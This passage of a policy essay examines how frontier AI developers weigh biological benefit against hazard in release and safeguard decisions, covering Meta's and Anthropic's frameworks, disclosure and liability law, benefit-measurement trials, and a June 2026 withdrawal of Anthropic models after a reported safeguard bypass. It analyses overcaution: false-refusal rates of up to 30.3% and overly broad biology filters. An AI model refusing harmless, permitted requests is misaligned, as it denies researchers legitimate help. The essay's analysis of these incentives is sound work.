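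Anthropic introduced risk reports in February 2026. In the same revision, as Williams and Freund describe, it dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level. These changes are related because a developer that may exceed a fixed level of risk has to explain what benefit would justify doing so. It could leave benefit out of the argument if it promised never to exceed that level.

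### Meta's benefit clause

In its first framework, Meta (2025) promised to "take into account both potential risks and benefits" when deciding how to develop and release any model below its critical threshold. This tied benefit to release more directly than OpenAI's rule does, but benefit mattered less than the wording suggests. The category just below critical was high risk, and Meta would not release a high-risk model outside the company until mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. Benefit could influence how Meta developed a high-risk model or released a moderate-risk one, but it could not justify releasing a high-risk model, even one that might help design many vaccines.

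Meta dropped that promise from the thresholds section of its 2026 framework, which weakened the connection between benefits and the release decision. Meta did not list the removal in the change log. It kept a separate "Benefits Assessment" section almost word for word. In that section, Meta says that considering benefits is important but that quantifying them is "an imperfect science", because benefits emerge over different periods and many discoveries contribute to the same result. It says quantifying risk is imperfect too. Meta also lists a model's anticipated benefits at the planning stage, and notes that final decisions on moderate-risk models "may also consider additional factors".

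Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published three weeks later, shows the new framework in use. Meta judged that the model probably posed a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and a moderate or lower risk with them, and released it on that basis. Meta does not quantify benefit in either the summary or the account of its decision. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July, has the same general outline. It gives the model's position relative to the risk thresholds, then describes the process that led to its release.

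The Muse Spark scorecard also measures refusals unevenly. The deployed system refused 98.0% of dangerous requests on BioTIER, while three rival models refused between 59.2% and 95.4%. Meta can evidently measure false refusals too, since the scorecard gives rates for general requests, cybersecurity and tasks done by AI agents, but it gives no separate figure for biology. One would be useful, because safeguards greatly increased false refusals in cybersecurity. Muse Spark alone wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity requests in chat. With the safeguards of Meta's public assistant added, the rate rose to 17.6% in its slower "thinking" mode and 30.3% in its default mode.

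Meta's experience suggests that a written commitment to consider benefits is not enough to make a company measure them. OpenAI, by contrast, published four sets of benefit tests for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 even though its framework's release rule does not mention benefit. The wording of the frameworks is therefore a good explanation for why benefit scores have no stated effect on release, but a poor one for why developers measure so little benefit.

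### The same model under two rules

A net-benefit rule would allow a release if the expected good exceeded the expected harm. The numbers below are invented to show how this rule differs from a threshold rule.

Suppose a model without safeguards adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an event that kills one million people, and also saves 2,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. The expected toll is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. Release therefore saves an expected net 1,000 lives a year, and the net-benefit rule allows it. If the added chance is 0.3 percentage points, the expected toll is 3,000 deaths a year, which exceeds the lives saved by 1,000, and the rule forbids release. Expected deaths equal lives saved when the added chance is 0.2 percentage points.

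Suppose a developer with a threshold rule releases a model only if the added chance is at most 0.02% a year. It refuses to release the model without safeguards in both cases, and it would do so whether the model saved 20 lives a year or 200,000.

In practice the developer would add safeguards. Suppose it can choose between a narrow filter that removes 90% of the risk and 10% of the benefit, and a broad filter that removes 95% of the risk and 50% of the benefit.

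| Added yearly chance without safeguards | Filter | Added yearly chance with filter | Expected deaths a year | Lives saved a year | Net lives saved | Within the 0.02% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | No |
| 0.1% | Narrow | 0.01% | 100 | 1,800 | 1,700 | Yes |
| 0.1% | Broad | 0.005% | 50 | 1,000 | 950 | Yes |
| 0.3% | None | 0.3% | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | No |
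| 0.3% | Narrow | 0.03% | 300 | 1,800 | 1,500 | No |
| 0.3% | Broad | 0.015% | 150 | 1,000 | 850 | Yes |

Under the net-benefit rule, the narrow filter is better than no filter at either starting risk, so both rules lead to a release with safeguards, but they differ on how broad the safeguards should be. When the model starts at 0.1%, both filters meet the limit, so the threshold rule gives the developer no reason to choose the narrow one. A cautious developer might choose the broad filter, which prevents 50 more expected deaths a year but gives up 800 lives that the model would have saved. When the model starts at 0.3%, the threshold rule forbids the narrow filter, which would save 650 more lives on balance than the broad one.

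Frontier developers already put safeguards on models that cross their biological thresholds, so choosing between filters is closer to the decisions they face. A benefit figure would matter more for deciding how much biology content to block than for deciding whether to release a model.

### Reasons to leave benefit out

The calculation gives a million deaths in one event the same weight as a million separate deaths. Many people would disagree, because a catastrophe on that scale would also overwhelm hospitals and could bring down governments. Over ten years, the model that starts at 0.1% with no filter would save 20,000 lives and carry about a 1% chance of killing a million people. Anyone who thinks a death in such a catastrophe is more than twice as bad as an ordinary death should reject that release.

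The choice between filters is less sensitive to this. When the model starts at 0.3%, the narrow filter saves 800 more lives than the broad one and causes 150 more expected deaths. The broad filter would be better only if a catastrophic death counted for more than five ordinary ones. But if the event could kill ten million people, the extra expected deaths would rise to 1,500, and the broad filter would be better even if all deaths counted equally. When nobody knows how bad the worst case is, a fixed limit on risk gives some protection against underestimating its severity.

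Uncertainty about the probability is another reason to use a threshold, because a developer can more easily judge that a risk is too high than say exactly how high it is. The decision on the unfiltered model reverses between probabilities of 0.1% and 0.3%, and no current hazard evaluation is precise enough to distinguish the two.

Another argument for setting thresholds only for harm is that some harms are irreversible. OpenAI and Meta reflect this in their frameworks, which cover only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. Nobody can undo a pandemic, but a delayed treatment can still help future patients. This limits the loss from delay, although the treatment comes too late for patients who die waiting. In the example, holding the model back for three months to improve its safeguards would lead to about 500 deaths, while releasing it with inadequate safeguards could lead to a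 million.

Developers also have an interest in the result of the assessment. Under a net-benefit rule, a company could justify more danger by claiming more benefit. If it claimed that the unfiltered model would save 4,000 lives a year instead of 2,000, even the 0.3% version would pass. A threshold rule removes that incentive, but the company still judges the hazard of its own product. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because expensive safeguards or a pause would follow. They also warn that under the new policy the company will "effectively be grading its own homework". Leaving benefit out reduces the problem of self-assessment, but having independent assessors judge both hazard and benefit would address it more directly.

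Perhaps the best argument for harm-only thresholds is that developers rarely have to choose between safety and benefit, because good safeguards can preserve most of the benefit. The narrow filter keeps 90% of it. The argument is convincing if real filters are that narrow. Anthropic's first filters for Fable 5 probably were not, since the company soon removed most of the biology blocks. Better filters may explain some of the reduction, but many of the original blocks must have been unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard.

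### Reasons to count it

A threshold already implies a judgement about benefit, because no developer sets the acceptable risk at zero. The 0.02% limit in the example allows up to 200 expected deaths a year. That may be reasonable for a model that speeds up cancer research, but it would be very hard to defend for a model used mainly to write advertisements, and the same limit applies to both. Leaving benefit out can therefore make a rule too lenient towards models that do little good, as well as too strict in other cases.

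Some benefits also reduce the risk that the framework is meant to control. Suppose the model that starts at 0.3% has the narrow filter, so it adds 0.03% to the yearly chance of a catastrophic pandemic. If it also helps vaccine makers and disease-monitoring laboratories enough to cut the chance of such a pandemic from other causes by 0.05%, the model makes such a pandemic less likely overall. A hazard evaluation would detect only the increase. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* makes a related argument, that societies will need AI capabilities to strengthen their defences "faster than they increase risk". Testing how well a given model helps attackers is not enough to show whether it does this.

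Meta accepts this reasoning for cybersecurity. When a model reaches the threshold there, Meta commits to studying how much it helps attackers compared with defenders, and to considering ways of giving defenders better access. Its rules for biology contain no such commitment. Defenders may gain less from the same model in biology, because a new vaccine takes much longer to test, make and distribute than the few days in which a software company can sometimes fix a flaw. That is a reason to expect a less favourable comparison, but Meta would still have to make the comparison to know.

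These arguments are weak grounds for releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, because the possible error is large and the benefit estimates are easy to inflate. They are much stronger when a developer is choosing among safeguards that all bring the catastrophic risk within the limit, because the remaining question is how much useful research to give up for a further reduction.

### Where benefit enters without a number

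Developers consider benefit when they set thresholds. Meta said it designed its 2025 thresholds to prevent catastrophe "without unduly hindering innovation" in models that pose no catastrophic risk. In 2026 it changed its main test from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute to" one. That should bring more models under restrictions, but Meta doesn't estimate how much legitimate work the change would affect. Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, saying the new wording better tracks the threat.

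Deciding how broad the safeguards should be involves a similar judgement. OpenAI describes its task in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* as "enabling scientific advancement while maintaining the barrier to harmful information". A safeguard's burden is easier to measure when it falls on the developer. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Measuring how much a biology filter hinders outside scientists would require a study of what they were trying to do when it blocked them.

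Benefit has its clearest effect in trusted access, although the developer may judge a customer's purpose without measuring the benefit, as with GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Meta sees "numerous potential benefits" in giving trusted researchers a model with fewer restrictions on chemistry and biology. In May 2026 OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense, a programme for trusted developers of defences against pandemics and other biological threats.

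A trusted access programme can also bring the two rules closer together. Suppose the developer puts the broad filter on the model that starts at 0.3%, then exempts a group of vetted laboratories. The filter alone would stop the model from saving 1,000 lives a year, and the exemptions recover 700 of them. They also raise the added risk from 0.015% to 0.017%, because someone at one of the laboratories might misuse the model. The model now saves 1,700 lives a year against 170 expected deaths, a net gain of 1,530. That is slightly better than the narrow filter's 1,500, and the risk stays within the 0.02% limit. If the exemptions recovered only 200 lives, the net gain would be 1,030, well below the narrow filter's. The developer would therefore have to find out how much of the blocked research came from users it could vet.

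## Disclosure law, liability and claims of benefit

The major disclosure laws for frontier AI require developers to report on severe harm but let them choose whether to report on benefit. These laws may help keep model reports one-sided, but they cannot have made them so, because their requirements took effect later. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and the three reports that Reed and colleagues compared appeared in spring 2025. The EU's duties for the most capable models began in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026.

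### What developers have to report

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The company must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Systemic risk includes harm to public health, but the Act does not require the company to assess improvements in public health. The company must also keep technical documentation that covers the model's intended tasks and its evaluation results. Those results could include scores on useful biology tasks, but the documentation is for regulators, not the public.

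The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they meet these duties. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a company sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and describe how the company decided to proceed, but it does not have to include evidence of benefit. In the chapter's introduction, signatories recognise the value of methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. To show that it had achieved this, a company would have to measure those abilities with and without the safeguards, so the code gives companies a reason to run benefit evaluations but does not require them.

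California's SB 53 has more influence on what the public sees. When a company with annual revenue above $500 million releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, which must be either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). Developers must also state a model's intended uses, but they need not show that it performs well at them. The opening findings of SB 53 list advances in medicine among the potential benefits of AI, but the law does not require evidence of those benefits.

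A developer can meet the California requirements in a system card, so it breaks no rule by adding a chapter on life science. It does have to be careful with benefit claims that concern catastrophic risk, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The prohibition would probably cover a claim that a model made pandemics less likely overall because it helped vaccine makers more than attackers. A claim that the model saves chemists time would fall outside it.

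California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against established risk-management practice and found a median score of 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions. The fine gives companies another reason to keep their promises vague, including any promise to weigh benefits. Meta dropped its promise to weigh benefits about three months after SB 53 took effect, which is consistent with a legal motive, although that motive is only a guess.

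New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows the California law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have barred the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but the amendments removed that clause. Courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing it with the benefit of taking it, so the clause could have given developers a legal reason to document benefit.

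The 2026 federal arrangements are voluntary. In a June executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to design a framework that lets developers give the government early access to certain models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models qualify. The order contains no biology test, no request for evidence of benefit and no penalty for developers.

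The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it covers benefit. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released a coalition letter urging the president to publish the framework.

Later that month, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight as its subjects, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Neither article lists a commitment concerning benefit.

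| Rule | What developers report about risk | Benefit | Penalty for a false or missing statement about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tests, risk assessments and serious incidents, to regulators | Unmentioned in the systemic-risk duties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | A full report to the AI Office, and a public summary where needed | Preserving it is encouraged, reporting it is not required | None of its own, but a company that fails the duties behind it faces the Act's fines |
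| California, SB 53 | Public summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Permitted | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Much the same as in California | Permitted | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| June executive order | Nothing compulsory | Unmentioned | None |
| White House Accord | Voluntary controls and audits | Not among the reported commitments | None in law |

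A company with limited staff will give priority to the tests it can be fined for omitting, which may be why hazard chapters are longer and more regular than life-science chapters. The risk of fines does not explain why Anthropic labels a crop-defence exercise only as evidence of danger, since describing the same result as a benefit would have been legal everywhere and taken almost no effort.

### When a benefit claim becomes a legal risk

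Perhaps companies avoid numerical benefit claims because regulators can take action against them for claims they can't support. The US Federal Trade Commission expects companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before advertising them, and expects stronger scientific evidence for claims about health. In 2025 the commission acted against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The commission alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate in independent testing on general text.

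Under consumer-protection law, how much evidence a company needs depends on what it claims. If Anthropic advertised that Mythos 5 solved 83.9% of a set of biology puzzles, it would need to have run the test properly and described it fairly. If it advertised that the model takes six months off vaccine development, it would need evidence about vaccine development, probably from a comparison with teams working without the model. The law therefore gives companies a good reason not to turn a test score into a prediction about medicine, but little reason to avoid the comparison, which would supply the evidence for such a claim.

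The law may also push companies towards vague wording. The general claim about new therapeutics in Anthropic's launch announcement is harder to prove false than a claim of six months, even though a laboratory learns much less from it.

Numbers about safety carry the same legal risk. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals, over its claim that the software's rate of severe errors was below 1 in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing. System cards still include many figures on safeguards, so fear of such cases probably does not explain why they leave out figures on benefit.

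Medical-device law gives companies a narrower reason for caution. In the United States, software can count as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and regulators can infer that intention from advertising. EU law also considers promotional statements. A company that advertised a chatbot as able to diagnose sepsis could therefore need approval for it as a medical device. But a tool that helps a chemist choose which molecules to make does not diagnose or treat anyone. Most of the missing benefit evidence concerns research of that kind, so device law does little to explain why it is missing.

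Securities law matters more as developers go public. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* mentions that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a US share offering by June, and the company made its filing public in October. Investors can sue over a material misstatement in an offering's registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. US law protects some predictions that come with adequate warnings, but not those made in initial public offerings. A company would therefore take a legal risk if it forecast in its registration document that a model will halve the cost of drug discovery.

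Fraud rules also apply to private companies. In 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company, with telling investors that AI completed most purchases automatically when the true rate was effectively zero.

Securities law also applies to statements about hazard. An investor who lost money after a disaster could argue that the company had understated the danger. Anthropic's approaching share offering might explain general caution in 2026, but not why the company would be more cautious about benefits than about hazards, or why its earlier reports had the same imbalance.

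### Liability for harm

American tort law gives companies some reason to include benefit in their reports. This counts against another explanation for its omission, which is that companies fear lawsuits if someone uses a model to cause a disaster.

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A precaution is required if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. If a precaution removes only part of the risk, the court should weigh its burden against only that part.

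Applying the two filters from the earlier hypothetical example to the model that starts at an added risk of 0.1% a year shows how benefit enters the formula.

| Precaution | Expected deaths prevented a year | Lives no longer saved a year | Due under the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the narrow filter | 900 | 200 | Yes |
| Replacing it with the broad filter | 50 | 800 | No |

A company that chose the narrow filter could cite the 800 lives in its defense only if it had evidence for them. Without it, the court would weigh 50 expected deaths against the cost of adjusting some software, and the company would probably lose the argument.

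A court might not count lives saved elsewhere, but the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, supports counting them. It lists three factors for judging how useful a defendant's conduct was: the social value of the interest at stake, the chance that the conduct would advance that interest, and whether a less dangerous course would have served it as well. A benefit evaluation is evidence on the second factor. Under the third, a court would ask why the developer had not restricted the riskiest abilities to vetted laboratories.

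Product liability can make evidence of benefit even more valuable. Under the risk-utility test, a court decides whether a design is defective by weighing its dangers against its usefulness, usually in comparison with a safer alternative. California's Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull* (1978) that once an injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design-defect claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

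A published hazard finding can help someone who sues the developer. After a real attack, a lawyer could use the attack-planning results in Anthropic's June card to show that the company had foreseen the danger. The company would answer that it had done what a careful developer should do by testing the model and adding safeguards, and that the attacker was to blame. Publishing also adds less legal risk than it first appears, because the company might have had to hand over the results during the lawsuit anyway. Still, a company concerned only with lawsuits would be unlikely to volunteer pages of evidence about what its model could do for a weapons maker while leaving out evidence for its own defence.

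One better version of the liability explanation is that juries dislike seeing a company trade lives for something else. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi reported experiments in which mock jurors punished companies more heavily for having carried out a cost-benefit analysis of a safety measure. A developer might reasonably fear the reaction to a document showing that it accepted 50 more expected deaths to save 800 lives. That fear is a much stronger reason not to publish the comparison than not to test whether the model helps biologists.

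Courts rarely hold anyone liable for withholding a benefit. If a filter blocks a virologist and a vaccine arrives a year late as a result, the patients who missed it will have almost no prospect of suing the developer. If the filter lets through a question whose answer helps an attacker, the victims may have a case. Developers therefore have a legal reason to block too much and little legal reason to measure the benefits lost. This could help explain why they report refusals of dangerous biology questions more carefully than refusals of harmless ones.

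Both versions are inferences from incentives. OpenAI does not mention lawsuits when it explains why it keeps benefit and hazard tests apart. The threat of a lawsuit may also have less effect than the formulas suggest when the potential harm is a catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than it owns and a pandemic could do far more damage than that.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

A published hazard finding could also lead a government to restrict the model. Developers had reason to consider this risk after June, when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 three days after releasing them.

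On 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon gave officials a report on how its researchers had got around the safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. The next day, Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

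The official legal ground was foreign military use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in the letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models or obtain them through others, according to iTnews, which cites a copy seen by Reuters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain in the letter which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

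The bypass is the best-documented trigger. An administration official told Axios that Commerce acted after another company claimed to have got past the safeguards (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). White House adviser David Sacks gave a similar account and added that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, 2026). Anthropic agreed that the bypass was the issue but disputed its importance. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

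Evidence for a further motive is weaker. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access. According to Nolan, Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this with the company.

The models' capabilities evidently mattered too. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A bypass that revealed nothing special may still have caused alarm because officials worried about what else a user might get out of this particular model.

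Nobody has documented how officials judged its capabilities. Anthropic had given them public grounds for concern in April, when it first shared a Mythos model and warned that the model's skill at finding security flaws made it too risky to distribute widely (Fortune, 2026). But officials also had other sources of information, since the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also said that the government makes independent assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Published cyber findings may have contributed to the government's view, but that is an inference.

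The reasons officials gave concern software flaws, cyber capability and foreign military intelligence. Anthropic's accounts of the events also concern cybersecurity. Nothing in them suggests that the biological attack-planning exercise, the virology scores or the rice-blast result played any part.

Benefit played no visible part either. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties sent Commerce a letter, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), noting that scientific research and healthcare increasingly relied on frontier models. They asked 12 questions about the legal authority, the technical evidence and the criteria for restoring access, but none about whether the department had considered the research that would stop. Nolan quotes a British MP as saying that UK hospitals and researchers had been using Fable 5, but a benefit score in the system card would have had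 no obvious relevance to a decision about foreign military intelligence.

The withdrawal could still change what developers disclose. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, warned that it might discourage them from being open with the government about their models. If so, they would probably withhold evidence of dangerous capabilities first, which would make reports less focused on hazard. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the government, yet it published detailed hazard results for its next models in September and November. This is some evidence against a large effect, although outsiders cannot know what OpenAI might have left out.

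Anthropic changed its safeguards by training a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure.

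## Why benefit is hard to measure, and whether hazard is easier

The law allows developers to publish evidence of benefit, so they may leave it out because it is too hard to collect. Some of it clearly is, since nobody can know on release day how many lives a model will save. But the difficulty depends on whether a developer wants to measure the model's performance on a set task, the help it gives a scientist, or the treatments that eventually result. Hazard evaluations face most of the same problems, and some of those problems are worse for hazard than for benefit.

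### What a benchmark score measures

LABBench2, the source of Anthropic's scores on patents and clinical trials, contains 1,912 tasks. Biologists who had PhDs or were studying for them wrote most of the questions about literature and protocols (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, *LABBench2*, 2026). For a protocol question, the writer takes a real laboratory method, introduces one error, such as a wrong incubation temperature, describes the failed result and asks what went wrong. The model has to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list.

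Some tasks have many correct answers, so a program checks the model's answer. When the model designs primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark which stretch to copy, the program simulates the copying reaction to see whether they would work. In the cloning tasks, the model writes a complete plan for assembling a piece of DNA, and another program simulates the steps.

About two-thirds of the tasks involve finding, reading or judging documents, and only 14 require a complete cloning plan. A model could therefore raise its overall score considerably by getting better at reading tables, without getting better at planning experiments. Laurent and colleagues chose abilities that are both fundamental to research and easy to measure, and they acknowledge leaving out laboratory work, ambiguous goals and projects that take days or weeks of trial and error.

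OpenAI's LifeSciBench is closer to the work scientists do each day. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, all with PhDs and at least two years in industry. In one task, the model receives gene-activity data from a slice of a cervical tumour and has to recommend one or two targeted therapies. Each task has its own marking scheme, with 25 criteria on average, and a response passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks and the ordinary GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%.

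Another 453 experts reviewed the tasks, and 98.3% agreed that they reflected real life-science work. This is good evidence that the tasks resemble research, but it doesn't show that the answers speed research up. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind passed less than a fifth of the time but earned at least half the points. An experienced chemist might spot a missing step in such an answer in a minute, while a newcomer might follow it and order the wrong reagents. The model gets only one attempt, with no follow-up questions, so the score doesn't include the corrections a scientist would make or the time they would take.

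In *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), OpenAI warns against treating the scores as a direct measure of research impact and names studies in working laboratories as the next step. Such studies could also make the benchmarks more informative. For harmful tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores with an equation of the form

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where each BM is a score and each β is the weight it deserves. The same equation would work for useful tasks, but somebody would first have to run trials with several models to find the weights.

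### What a trial with working biologists would need

A biosecurity trial provides the best evidence that scores can mislead. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, then tested whether models like this helped beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

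The main outcome was whether people could complete three of the five tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a gene-therapy virus. Among people with the models, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped somewhat, because people who had them got further through the intermediate steps. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

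Uplift can be much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Neither result measures what a pharmaceutical company's staff would gain. A trial with working biologists could use a similar design.

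Many biologists already use AI, so comparing a new model with no AI would measure the value of AI in general. Comparing it with last year's model would show what the new release adds. Either way, the organisers have to keep the control group from using the new model. Hong and colleagues used firewalls, but four of the 76 people in their control group still reported occasional use of AI. Many of the experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) wanted participants in safety trials to have some AI training. Training both groups avoids confusing the effect of the training with the effect of the model.

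The task should be something biologists already do, such as assembling a plasmid, a ring of DNA that can carry a gene into a cell. They should use the version of the model that customers get, including its safeguards.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or lengthy writing without improving the ability the trial is meant to measure. Having biologists make a plasmid avoids this problem because sequencing shows whether the plasmid is correct. The organisers could record how many days each biologist took to make a correct one. Anyone grading written plans should not know which biologists had the model.

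The trial has to last long enough for mistakes to appear, since a plan that looks good on the second day may fail in the laboratory on the tenth. But the guidelines also recommend keeping the same version of the model throughout, so a long trial may end up testing an outdated one. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as they came out, which kept the trial current but made it harder to tell which model had helped.

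After one laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), its organisers gave up on statistical tests altogether and recommended describing in detail how people's work changes when they have the model. Such a description would help explain why a model is or isn't useful, but a developer could not use it to say how much time the model saves or to rule out a dangerous amount of help.

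Money is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. METR puts the cost of the eight-week trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for a leading virology benchmark and $2.9 million for the original LAB-Bench. Staff were harder to find than money, and the trial took four people more than a year. METR also expects trials with experts to be harder than trials with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. Defining success is much less of a problem for routine work such as making a plasmid.

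### How much a small trial can detect

Developers' published trials of hazard have been far smaller. The main problem with a small trial is that people differ in ability, so one group may do better by luck. Statisticians express the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. By convention, a trial should have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real effect. The smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly

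d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the limit on false alarms, and 0.84, for the power.

In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, which the Future of Life Institute describes, each group had eight to ten people. With nine people per group, d = 2.8 × √(2/9), or about 1.3. The table compares this value with those for Anthropic's trial of chemists for Mythos 5 and two larger hypothetical trials.

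| People with the model | People without it | Smallest effect with 80% power, in standard deviations | Share of the control group that the average model user would outscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 1.9 | 97% |
| 9 | 9 | 1.3 | 91% |
| 63 | 63 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 150 | 150 | 0.3 | 63% |

The formula is slightly optimistic for small groups. A more exact calculation gives 2.2 for the chemists and 1.4 for groups of nine.

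Small trials can still detect very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues found that Opus 4 multiplied people's scores by 2.5, which was statistically significant, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 multiplied them by 1.7, which was not. A 70% improvement would matter a great deal if it were real, but the trial could not distinguish it from luck. A non-significant result in a trial of this size is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, or that it is useless to scientists.

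A statistically significant result can also overstate the effect. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, a trial with nine people in each group would detect it less than a fifth of the time. The measured effect would have to be at least one standard deviation to be significant, so when the trial did detect the effect, the estimate would be at least double the true value.

The chemists' trial had only three controls, so one unusually weak chemist among them could account for much of the difference between the groups. If all seven chemists with the model outscored all three without it, the result would be fairly convincing, because luck alone would produce that ranking only one time in 120. Readers can't tell whether this happened without seeing each chemist's score.

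Vaccaro and colleagues want hazard trials to have 95% power because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. For benefit, a false claim of usefulness is the more worrying error because the developer profits from it. The *Principles and Guidelines* would cut the acceptable chance of a false positive to 0.5% for any new causal claim. At 80% power, that raises the number of people needed to detect an effect of half a standard deviation from 63 to 107 per group. This is demanding, but companies that can recruit 173 scientists to write test questions could meet it.

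### From faster research to treatments

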